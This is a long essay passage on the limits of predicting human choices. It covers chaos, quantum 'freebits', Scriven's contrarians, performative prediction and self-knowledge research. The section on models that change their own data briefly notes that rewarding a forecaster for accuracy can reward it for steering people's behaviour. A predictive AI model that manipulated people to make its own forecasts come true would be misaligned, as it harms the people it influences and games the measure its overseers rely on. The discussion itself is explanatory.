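The job offer is a harder case. Suppose Nadia leans towards accepting at 60% of moments and towards refusing at the other 40%, and chaos determines which are which. If she thought about it at 101 moments and went with the majority, she would accept about 98% of the time. Her deliberation would average the chaos away, much as RIKEN's network does. If she leaned towards accepting at only 51% of moments, she would accept about 58% of the time. So the reply works for considered decisions unless the reasons are nearly balanced, as her oldest friend believes hers are. It also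 assumes that the moments are independent, and the effect of a chance remark that left her gloomy all week would not average out.

The reply fails for the train doors. Nadia has no time to average anything and no reason to favour either door, so a single momentary leaning could decide which one she takes. If chaos limits any predictions of behaviour, it should limit predictions of choices like this one.

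A second reply is that a chaotic system can have predictable statistics. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be higher than in January. Heninger and Johnson accept this for fairly simple chaotic systems. They add that some systems can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start, and that in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

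This reply is strongest where the first one fails. If Nadia has used the left-hand door 60 of the last 100 times, a forecast of 60% may be well calibrated even though nobody can say which door she will take on Friday. The reply also works for her journey to the office, which she has made hundreds of times. It is weakest for the job offer, because she will decide on it only once and a forecaster has to rely on other people who had similar offers. She could also come to see the offer early on as either an escape or a betrayal of her mother, and interpret everything else in that light. Her decision would then resemble the systems that can go several ways.

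Experiments on very simple choices suggest that some statistical information remains after the exact details are lost. In a study Aaronson discusses, Soon and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose freely between two buttons, and could predict the choice at least four seconds ahead, but only about 60% of the time. Aaronson is unimpressed, because a simple program he wrote to predict key presses, like the browser game named after him, did better without a scanner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Soon and colleagues left long gaps between choices to stop people from falling into patterns. Scanners also average over huge numbers of neurons, so the 60% result doesn't show how accurate predictions from far more detailed measurements could be.

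The third reply is that a planner doesn't have to predict everything. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the disks, where its motion is chaotic, by catching it with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. On LessWrong, a commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that this defeats his point, because he set out to show a limit on skill but showed only a limit on forecasting. A later reviewer there quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to go on.

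The commenter is right that an agent can do very well in a game it cannot predict. Someone who wants to speak to Nadia can wait at her office on Monday, or stand where they can see both train doors on Friday. A company that needs to fill the job can keep a second candidate in reserve, which makes her decision matter less. But if the company's survival depended on hiring Nadia in particular, it would still want to know what she would decide.

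The commenter also claims that fast corrections can replace long forecasts, as in the machines that confine the violently unstable plasma in a fusion reactor. AI Impacts had already considered this. To hold a chaotic system on course, the controller has to make corrections that are as fine as the disturbances, and make them faster than errors grow. Somebody outside Nadia's brain cannot do this if the disturbances begin with molecules inside it.

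### Unpredictable even in probability

All three replies allow a forecaster to fall back on probabilities. Aaronson explores the possibility that for some human decisions even probabilistic forecasts would fail. He says he is sceptical of his own proposal, and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it.

Scott Aaronson's "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the exact probability that it will decay in any given period. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for cases where there is no agreed way to assign a probability, such as whether humans will contact an alien civilisation in the next 500 years. Aaronson does not think people would be especially free if their behaviour were merely random, like radioactive decay. He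 asks whether any observer that physics allows would face Knightian uncertainty about what people will do.

Chaos alone would not make exact prediction impossible in principle, because no law of classical physics limits how precisely a predictor can measure the starting state. Quantum physics does have such a law, the no-cloning theorem, under which no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state described by two numbers, a and b. The state of two copies would be described by the products a², ab and b². Quantum laws can only turn a state into one whose numbers are sums of multiples of a and b, so they can never produce these products. Nor can a predictor measure a and b directly, because a measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

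Aaronson then supposes that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have survived from the beginning of the universe without anything recording their state. No known law fixes the universe's first state or even gives probabilities for it, so nobody could assign probabilities to a freebit either. A freebit might reach Nadia as part of a particle of light. An electron in her brain absorbs the particle, a few molecules move slightly differently, a channel in the wall of a neuron opens, and the neuron fires when it otherwise would not have. Chaos amplifies this change, and she takes the left-hand door.

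Several discoveries would refute this proposal. The most direct would be showing that outsiders can predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, which means getting every probability right. Physicists could also refute it by tracing all the qubits that reach people back to ordinary objects that a predictor could have examined, such as a laser in the next room that produced the light.

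Findings in neuroscience could also refute it. A single particle's effect might take far too long to grow large enough to influence a decision. Or the particle might leave visible traces besides its effect on Nadia, and the predictor could read those instead.

The problems with Aaronson's own candidate for a carrier of freebits show how much the proposal still lacks. The candidate is radiation left over from the early universe, which reaches everyone on earth. Much of it has travelled undisturbed for billions of years, but it set out some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, from hot matter that may count as an ordinary object with knowable statistics. Someone deep in a mine, where the radiation doesn't reach, would also apparently become predictable while there.

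Even if freebits exist, they might matter very little to a forecaster. Suppose they make the chance that Nadia takes the left-hand door anything between 40% and 60%, with no fact about which value is more likely. A system that always predicts 50% is never off by more than 10 percentage points. This adds at most 0.01 (0.1²) to its average squared error, while ordinary chance contributes at least 0.24. Freebits would matter much more if they could move the probability of accepting the job from 5% to 95%, but nothing in the proposal implies that. Aaronson thinks that a digital copy of a person might fool her closest friends and relatives for decades, even if its responses eventually diverged badly from hers.

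### From exact prediction to probabilities

The case against exact prediction is strong. The first premise is probably false about atoms, and the second is false for any system that keeps amplifying small errors. But if exact prediction fails, it follows only that some acts have a probability below 100% even for the best possible forecaster, and that probability could still be far from 50%. It may be impossible to forecast on Sunday night exactly how Nadia's pen will move on Monday morning, though the chance that she will be at her desk by ten is 97%.

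Neural chaos does not explain why forecasts of people's lives have been so poor, either. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews revealed causes that were large, ordinary facts, such as the death of Bella's father and Charles's move to the basement. A forecaster who had known these facts could have done better without any information about neurons. Anyone who blames a bad forecast on neural chaos has to show that no ordinary fact was missing.

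When an act depends on fine detail, a superhuman system will predict it hardly better than a much weaker one that knows the same statistics. In the train doors example, both will estimate a probability of 60%. Even a perfect scan of Nadia's brain might help only if someone took it seconds before she jumped.

Small choices can also have large consequences. Behind the left-hand door Nadia may meet a stranger who offers her a better job, and a year later she may be living in a third city. No system could have forecast this meeting on the Monday, but one could have given sensible odds that she would move within a year, based on how often people like her do. The more distant and specific the event, the closer the best forecast comes to the average rate for similar people, just as a weather forecast for next month comes close to the usual weather for that time of year.

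## Predictions that the person can learn or work out

A prediction about a person can change what she does if she finds out about it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Nadia might refuse the job because a system predicted that she would take it, or take it because the prediction gave her confidence.

A person can also work out a prediction without being told it. Scriven, the philosopher who suggested leaving choices to a random device, gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses on the spot to insure him. The driver can tell that the agent expects another serious accident. He may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

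### Scriven's argument

Scriven argued in 1965 that the obvious remedy, keeping predictions secret, does not work for contrarians, whose main aim is to do something other than what a predictor expects. In his view, there is no correct prediction about them to keep secret.

Whether someone is a contrarian depends on what is at stake. Suppose accepting the job is worth 10 to Nadia and refusing it is worth 6. If proving the system wrong is worth another 5, she will refuse when it predicts that she will accept, because 6 + 5 is more than 10, and accept when it predicts that she will refuse. If proving it wrong is worth only 1, she will accept in either case, so the system can tell her that she will accept without making the prediction false. Few people are contrarians about jobs, but Scriven thought the motive was common in cards, business, love and war.

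His argument has four steps:

1. A predictor works out a contrarian's choice from some body of information, which includes any laws and methods it relies on.
2. The contrarian has the same information, and can repeat the calculation before he has to choose.
3. If the information implies that he will go left, he discovers this and goes right.
4. The information therefore implied something false, so some of it was false. If all of it is true, it implies no prediction at all.

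A guess could still be right by luck, but nobody would have good reason to be confident in it. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor if the contrarian has it too.

Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that a man could not defy a predictor who knew everything about him. Someone guesses whether the man will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the man turns the other way. There is one chance in two that an all-knowing predictor would have announced the other direction, which the man might have been unable to defy. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched what the all-knowing predictor would have announced is 1 in 1,024. Scriven concluded that the man could defy any announced prediction of this kind. This is unsurprising, because he only has to hear the prediction and do the opposite.

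Reversing its prediction doesn't help the predictor against a contrarian who can work out what it will predict. If he is choosing among ten restaurants, knowing which one he will avoid doesn't reveal where he will eat. It would if there were only two, but he can repeat the reversal himself and act against the final prediction, however many times the predictor reverses it.

The predictor could also predict only the odds, rather than single choices. Scriven replied that a contrarian can defeat such predictions too. If the prediction is that he will go left 70% of the time, he goes left 30% of the time. But the same rule makes a prediction of 50% come true. To defeat that prediction, he has to do something else, such as always going left, and he needs a long series of choices because no single choice can refute it.

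### Who can out-calculate whom

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, accepted that a contrarian who repeats the predictor's calculation in time will defeat the prediction, but denied that this makes him unpredictable in principle. The predictor's failure would show that only if the predictor had everything it needed, including enough computing power to finish the calculation. The contrarian also needs enough computing power to finish, and how much each needs depends on how much the other has.

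Suppose predicting someone's calculation always takes one more step than the calculation itself. A predictor then needs 1,001 steps to predict a contrarian who uses 1,000. The contrarian would need 1,002 steps to repeat that prediction, but then the predictor would need 1,003. However many steps each of them has, the predictor can't have enough to predict the contrarian while the contrarian has enough to repeat the prediction.

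Scriven's argument assumes that such a pair exists, with both sides able to finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. It would be true if each side had a large enough shortcut for working out the other's calculation. For example, if each needed only ten steps plus half the number the other takes, both could finish in 20 steps. But then a predictor with perfect data and flawless reasoning would finish its calculation and get a false answer. Lewis and Richardson therefore read Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false.

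They also explain why it is easy to overlook. For any contrarian, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and for any predictor, there could be a contrarian with enough to defeat it. It doesn't follow that both could have enough at once, though it can seem to. Similarly, there is always a larger number, but two numbers can't each be larger than the other.

Without the premise, the outcome depends on whether the predictor or the contrarian can do more calculation. If the predictor finishes and the contrarian doesn't, the prediction is correct. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess, and the contrarian may be able to work out the guess and make it wrong.

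Scriven could have replied that a contrarian might be able to calculate without limit, and put off his choice until he had finished. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited as well. If either the predictor or the contrarian ever finished, the other could finish later, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes. But Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could calculate for ever, even in principle. Most real choices have a deadline anyway, and Nadia has only a week.

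Lewis and Richardson did not discuss superhuman systems, but their argument applies to them. A human contrarian can't repeat a calculation that would take him a thousand years, so he can't work out a secret prediction and defy it. If the system tells him the prediction, he only has to do the opposite, which takes hardly any calculation. Greater computing power therefore gives the system an advantage only while the prediction stays secret.

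The system would probably also have information that the contrarian lacks, and Scriven accepted that his argument fails if the contrarian is wrong about what the predictor knows. Suppose a man thinks a system has seen only his past choices. He works out that it would predict left from those choices, so he goes right. A system that knows he holds this mistaken belief can predict that he will go right.

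Even if the prediction is kept secret, the contrarian can still beat the system by tossing a coin or using a system of his own that is about as powerful. The prediction may also leak when somebody acts on it, as it did with the insurance agent. If Nadia's employer learns from a system that she will refuse, and starts to interview other people, she may hear about the interviews and guess why. Scriven advised a predictor with secret knowledge to wait until there is a great deal to gain before using it, because using it once may give it away.

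### Predictors inside the world

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) uses two machines to examine what contrarians reveal about determinism. At eleven o'clock, one machine must print a 0 or a 1 to predict which digit the other will display at noon. The other machine reads the printed digit and displays the opposite, so the prediction is always wrong. Neither machine needs free will or randomness for this to happen, and a faster predictor would also fail.

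Rummens and Cuypers treat this last point as an objection to Lewis and Richardson. The point is correct for predictions that the contrarian gets to read. But Lewis and Richardson were replying to an argument about predictions that he has to work out for himself, and speed does matter for those.

An external predictor, meaning an imaginary observer outside the universe, can predict what both machines will do because its prediction affects neither of them. If the first machine prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the observer can calculate that it will print 0 and that the other machine will therefore display 1. The printing machine is an embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts and can affect it. It can also work out that the other machine will display 1, but if it printed 1, the other machine would display 0. In a later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox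 of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) points out that such a machine can even store the correct answer, as long as it doesn't reveal it. Similarly, a system might be certain that Nadia will refuse once it tells her she will accept, yet have no correct prediction that it could give her.

Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for a predictor outside the universe. For a predictor inside it, predictability depends on how strongly the prediction affects the thing being predicted. An astronomer's calculations have a tiny gravitational effect on Jupiter, which she can ignore. If a person always did what he was told he would do, every prediction he heard about himself would come true.

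Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that determinism doesn't allow a perfect predictor inside the world, because deterministic laws fix the future only from the complete state of the universe, which nobody inside it can know. Suppose a predictor announces what a device will do one minute later. Radiation that sets out at that moment from 18 million kilometres away, the distance light travels in a minute, will arrive just as the device acts. Since nothing travels faster than light, no signal could have warned the predictor about it. The universe can therefore be deterministic even though the events that anyone could know about at a given time never completely determine what happens next.

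In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that a predictor might guess the missing facts correctly. It would then have a true description of the universe and the true laws, but its prediction would still fail when someone fed it to the device, so ignorance can't be the full explanation. Dorst proposes that the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens. That includes the failed prediction, so the predictor can't have had the right laws beforehand. He admits that this seems to require the controversial view that there are not yet any facts about the future.

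Distant radiation will hardly ever decide what Nadia does, so another part of Ismael's account matters more for forecasting people. Ismael says such a device is not difficult to predict when the prediction fed into it is someone else's. The difficulty arises when the predictor's own announcement helps cause what it is predicting. She adds that this interference can also work in the predictor's favour. When Nadia decides to take the job, her decision works much like a prediction that makes itself true.

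The philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks the problem lies in computation itself, not in being part of the universe. Takács explains Gijsbers's argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. It rests on a proof by Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so a program like H cannot exist.

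Gijsbers argues that a contrarian has the same structure as D. An observer outside the universe who used the same method as the predictor inside it would also fail. Gijsbers concludes that even someone with perfect knowledge of deterministic laws could not predict everything.

In reply, Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example works but denies that every case depends on Turing's result. In the two-machine example, anyone can work out what will happen, including the machine that has to print the wrong digit. He also thinks Gijsbers's conditions are too artificial to reveal much about people.

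Deadlines are another reason to agree with Rummens about people. Turing's proof concerns programs that may run forever. Running a program for a million steps is enough to find out what it does in those steps. If D had to finish within a million steps, it could defeat only a predictor that it could run within that limit, and the outcome would again depend on which side can do more calculation.

None of these arguments disproves determinism. Takács claims to refute "scientific determinism", but defines it as the view that science could in principle predict every event. Scriven thought that a contrarian's choice might be fully explainable afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it. The 2024 paper *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* denies that the problem has any implications for how predictable deterministic systems are. This claim seems too strong if it covers embedded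 predictors, since the printing machine cannot do its job under any circumstances.

### Published forecasts about groups

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces a similar problem in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast from a respected source changes the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect when predicting prices, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections.

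Let x be the share of the vote a pollster predicts a candidate will get, and R(x) the share the candidate gets after the pollster publishes x. The forecast comes true if R(x) = x. Since no share can be below 0% or above 100%, R(x) − x is zero or more when x is 0%, and zero or less when x is 100%. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, R(x) − x must equal zero for some x from 0% to 100%, so at least one forecast comes true after publication.

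For example, suppose a good forecast attracts some extra voters, so that

R(x) = 0.4 + 0.3x

The self-consistent forecast satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.3x, so x is about 57.1%. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 55%. If he then publishes 55% before an identical second election, she gets 56.5%. Each time he publishes the last result, the gap to 57.1% shrinks to three tenths of its size, from 7.1 points to 2.1 and then 0.6.

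A forecast can also partly defeat itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a candidate whose supporters stay at home because a forecast makes victory look certain. If p is her chance of winning without any forecast and x is the published chance, the paper's formula is:

actual chance = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(x − 0.5)²

If her chance would be 90% without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers it to about 64%. The forecast that matches her chance once it is published is about 78%, but publishing it still lowers her chance by 12 points.

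This formula is only an illustration, and a real pollster would have to find out how voters react. Some move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are. The 1954 proofs show that a self-consistent forecast exists, but a pollster who is wrong about the reaction will not find it.

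### Where no forecast comes true

The proof doesn't cover a contrarian whose reaction is all-or-nothing. Suppose x is now the announced probability that Nadia accepts, and she refuses if x is above 50% and accepts otherwise. R(x) is therefore 1 for every forecast up to 50% and 0 for every forecast above it. Only a forecast of 100% or 0% could match those outcomes, but she refuses after hearing 100% and accepts after hearing 0%. R(x) jumps from above x to below x without ever equalling x.

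Suppose a person always chooses whichever option is less likely according to the announced forecast. The best forecast to announce is then 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. Any other announcement has a larger error. Unlike her, a milder contrarian, who accepts with probability 1 − x when the announced probability of accepting is x, has a self-consistent forecast of 50%.

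Crowds are often easier to predict than individuals because their members don't all change their minds at the same point. Suppose each driver avoids a motorway if the predicted share of drivers using it is above his own limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Each driver either uses the motorway or avoids it, but if the forecast is x, the share who use it is 1 − x, which changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 50% comes true, but it isn't easy to find by trial and error. If the forecaster publishes 70%, only 30% of drivers use the motorway. If he then publishes 30%, 70% use it, and he can alternate between the two forever if he keeps publishing the last result.

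Scriven pointed out that even a crowd's response to a forecast can change abruptly, because many voters care about who is going to win. Suppose a candidate has the support of 53% of voters, but 6% of all voters desert him if a forecast puts him above 50%. He then gets 47% after a forecast above 50% and 53% after any other, so no forecast of his share comes true. If only 2% desert him, a forecast of 51% comes true.

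He also noted that Simon's pollster succeeds because he knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to one, which the voters themselves don't know. A contrarian rich enough to pay for his own polls could find out both. His one vote might not change an election by much, but it could spoil a forecast of the exact result.

A similar jump can occur without a contrarian, when the forecast reaches somebody who can help. Schools often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below some threshold. Suppose a girl has a 45% chance of finishing school without a tutor and a 65% chance with one, and the school provides a tutor whenever the forecast is below 50%. If the system predicts 45%, she gets a tutor and her chance rises to 65%, so the forecast helps her even though it is wrong by 20 points. If it predicts 65%, she gets no tutor and her chance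 stays at 45%. No forecast that the school acts on can be correct, even if the girl never hears about it.

### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it a general mathematical form in 2020. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, standard machine learning assumes that using a model doesn't affect the data it later predicts. A video site violates this assumption when it shows people the videos it expects them to like, because people are more likely to watch what the site shows them. The site then trains its next model on what they watched.

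The usual remedy for outdated models is to retrain them on new data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition compares three quantities:

- ε, how far the data shift when the model changes;
- β, how strongly a shift in the data affects the slope that training follows to reduce the model's error;
- γ, how sharply the error curves upwards around the model's best setting.

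Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining always converges on the same stable model. In the pollster example the ratio is 0.3, so his error shrank to three tenths of its previous size each time. In the school example, retraining never settles. Girls with tutors do well, so the new model predicts 65%, the school withdraws the tutors, and the next model predicts 45% again.

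A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict, and so have a smaller error. For the pollster's forecast of each voter's choice, the average squared error is R(1 − R) + (R − x)², by the formula for irreducible error and learning error. At the stable forecast of 57.1%, the error is 0.2449. If he publishes 62.5% instead, the candidate gets 58.75% and the error falls to 0.2438. His forecast of her total is now wrong, but more voters choose the same way, so each voter's choice is slightly easier to predict.

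The gain is tiny here, but it means rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can also reward it for influencing people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how firms with enough influence can push people towards whatever is most profitable. How well such deliberate influence works is a separate question from whether it would be profitable.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can always be calibrated, even where the response to them jumps, if the forecaster may choose its announcements partly at random. It also shows that an efficient method can find such forecasts. In Perdomo's example, the chance of a "yes" is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast comes true. But a forecaster who switches at random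 between 50% and a tiny amount more will see outcomes of 51% and about 49%, which average 50%. Only a test that treats those two nearly identical forecasts as different could detect the error.

Perdomo stresses that such a forecast may be of little use. Its squared error is about 0.25, almost the worst possible in his example. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, only 1% of people would say yes, and the error would be 0.01. The same random switching would also make forecasts look calibrated on average for an all-or-nothing contrarian who made a choice every day. They wouldn't help predict his choices, because he would accept whenever he heard 50% and refuse whenever he heard slightly more.

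The method also needs many similar cases to learn from. Its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A school with thousands of pupils can learn how its forecasts change their results, but Nadia will decide about this job only once, so a system would have to judge her reaction from other people's reactions or from her own reactions to other predictions. A superhuman system should do this better than any human forecaster. But if she is an all-or-nothing contrarian, no probability it announces to her can be correct, however well it understands how she reacts.

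Because of these effects, a researcher testing whether a system predicts people better than they predict themselves has to keep its forecasts sealed until people have chosen, and make sure that nobody acts on them in the meantime. A company that shows customers its forecasts, or uses them to decide what customers see, can't tell from their accuracy alone how much the forecasts influenced what customers did.

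## How well people know themselves, and what it would take to know them better

People know some things about themselves much better than others, so how well a person can compete with a machine at predicting herself depends on the question. Nadia may be right that she feels torn at this moment, wrong about how calm she usually is, and very bad at judging how she would feel after a year in another city. Self-knowledge covers at least five things: a person's traits, the causes of what she does, her future acts, her future feelings and her present experience. Psychologists have mostly studied these separately.

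### Traits

To find out whether people or their friends judge a trait better, a researcher needs a measure of it that comes from neither. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, used laboratory tasks. She had 165 people rate themselves, and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. To measure anxiety, she had participants give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern experimenter, who told them that experts would evaluate the speech. Assistants then watched videos of the speeches for nervous movements of the hands and mouth, as she explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010).

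People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. The two were equally accurate about assertiveness and talkativeness, although Vazire's theory predicts that friends will judge such visible behaviour better. In an older experiment in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, acquaintances did predict both traits better than people themselves did, so the evidence on visible traits is mixed.

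The friends overrated people's intelligence but still judged it more accurately than the people themselves did, because ratings that are all too high can still put people in the right order. The self-ratings got the order wrong. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their views of their own intelligence or looks had almost no relation to reality.

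### Causes

People usually have an answer when asked why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that these answers come from general beliefs about what causes what, not from observing one's own mind. In its best-known study, researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly.

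A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the theory. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some of them got a version without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Of the students who had read the passage, 86% said it made the scene more moving, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same. If the readers had been observing their own reactions, they should have done better than people who were only guessing.

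Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that they were no better than their participants at guessing which influences would matter.

People will also explain choices they never made. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph of the rejected woman, then asked why the participant had chosen her. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they gave reasons as fluently as usual, and one man praised earrings that the woman he had chosen was not wearing. The researchers called this choice blindness and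 later found it with jams, teas and moral opinions. It shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but choosing between strangers' faces is trivial, and most people would notice if a major choice, such as which city to move to, were switched.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that sceptics have misread the stockings study. Position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softest without knowing that its position made it feel that way. This may vindicate introspection, but a shop assistant who knows about the effect of position will still predict the shopper's choice better than she can.

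The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, which differed on nine features such as size and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated those weights from the choices alone. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research.

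About half of the people choosing homes went by a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly. Morris and colleagues also showed all of each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so people were probably not just inferring their weights from remembered choices. People were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had used a shortcut that ignores most of the features, than about their weights.

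These findings don't really conflict with the stockings study, because Morris and colleagues asked about features that participants could see and regarded as reasons, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would offer as a reason, such as a stocking being on the right. Nadia probably knows how much her mother's illness counts against the job, but she may not know that the rain on the day she visited the city counted too.

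### Future acts

People often overestimate how well they will behave. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) reviews experiments he ran with Nicholas Epley and Emily Balcetis. Students predicted how they and others would act in a situation, and the researchers then recorded what students did.

| Act | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
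| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

The last two rows suggest a reason for the optimism. Students knew that other people help less in a group, and estimated the drop quite well, at 22 points against an actual 27, but they expected the group to make no difference to their own behaviour. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two further experiments with the same pattern. A bad mood reduced donations to charity and anonymity increased cheating, and students expected both effects in others but not in themselves.

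Bias is only one part of accuracy. A student who overestimates her chance of voting could still know better than anyone else whether she is more likely to vote than her neighbour. But Dunning reports that students' predictions about their own voting correlated 0.51 with what they did, hardly better than the 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had five facts about each student, such as how interested the student was in the election. People who know someone well can make better predictions than that person does. Parents and roommates predicted how long students' romances would last better than the students did, and colleagues' ratings of US Navy officers predicted early promotion better than the officers' own ratings.

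Most of these participants were Western students predicting whether they would do something admirable. At a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while Spanish children's predictions were right on average. We shouldn't expect the same optimism when people predict ordinary choices, such as what they will have for lunch.

A system that can ask people to predict their own behaviour can match their accuracy by repeating their answers, and improve on it by correcting for known mistakes. If 83 of 100 students say they will buy a daffodil and only 43 of the 100 buy one, then at most 43 of the 83 (52%) were right. A forecaster who hears "I will" should therefore put the chance of a purchase at about half.

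### Future feelings and present experience

People also tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings, and for how long. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues published a study of university teachers who were, or had been, candidates for a permanent post. Those still waiting for a decision expected that success would leave them about 2.5 points happier over the following years than failure would, on a seven-point scale. Among former candidates, those who had succeeded were only about half a point happier than those who had failed.

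These studies compared one group's forecasts with another group's happiness, but later studies that followed the same people found similar errors. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the error comes from the questions. When a researcher asks someone how happy she will be in general if she loses an election, she may instead say how she will feel about losing it. Levine's participants were considerably more accurate when the questions before and after the event both concerned their feelings about it. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the bias also appears in studies with clearer questions. Even if they are right, people have some knowledge of their future feelings. A reanalysis of 16 studies, also from 2012, found a correlation of about 0.3 between predicted and actual feelings.

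Gilbert and colleagues found in 2009 that a stranger's experience can be a better guide to how much we'll enjoy something than our own imagination. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a profile, and others saw only how much one previous woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large, although most women thought the profile would be more useful. A company with records of how thousands of people felt after moving to another city could probably tell Nadia something about her second year there that she couldn't work out by imagining it.

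An outsider is least likely to know a person better than she knows herself when it comes to her present experience. If Nadia says that her head hurts, no instrument can show that it doesn't, because scientists find out what a pattern of brain activity means by asking people what they feel. Her descriptions can still be wrong. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes psychologists as polarised over whether introspection can ever be accurate, with Nisbett and Wilson among the pessimists. In his own method, a beeper sounds at random, the person notes what was in her mind just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions her closely about it.

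When Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey did this with 30 students in 2008, about a quarter of the moments contained inner speech, but the share ranged from none to three quarters across students. Hurlburt says that people who are certain they think in words often discover that they seldom do. So people can be wrong about what their experience is usually like. But the correction still comes from their own reports, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that even careful reports of this kind are reliable. A superhuman system could notice contradictions between the reports, but it would have nothing else to check them against.

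### Whose answer counts as the truth

Studies of whether computers know people better than people do usually avoid this difficulty by counting the person's own answers as correct. An anonymous reviewer told Vazire that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings". By that standard, nobody can know a person's traits better than she does, because she scores 100% by definition. If a man thinks of himself as even-tempered but shouts at his colleagues every week, a system that detects his temper is marked wrong.

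*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality questionnaire. A statistical model predicted their scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, with a correlation of 0.56. Facebook friends who filled in a short questionnaire about them reached 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed about 10 Likes to match a colleague, 70 to match a friend, 150 to match a parent or sibling, and 300 to match a husband or wife.

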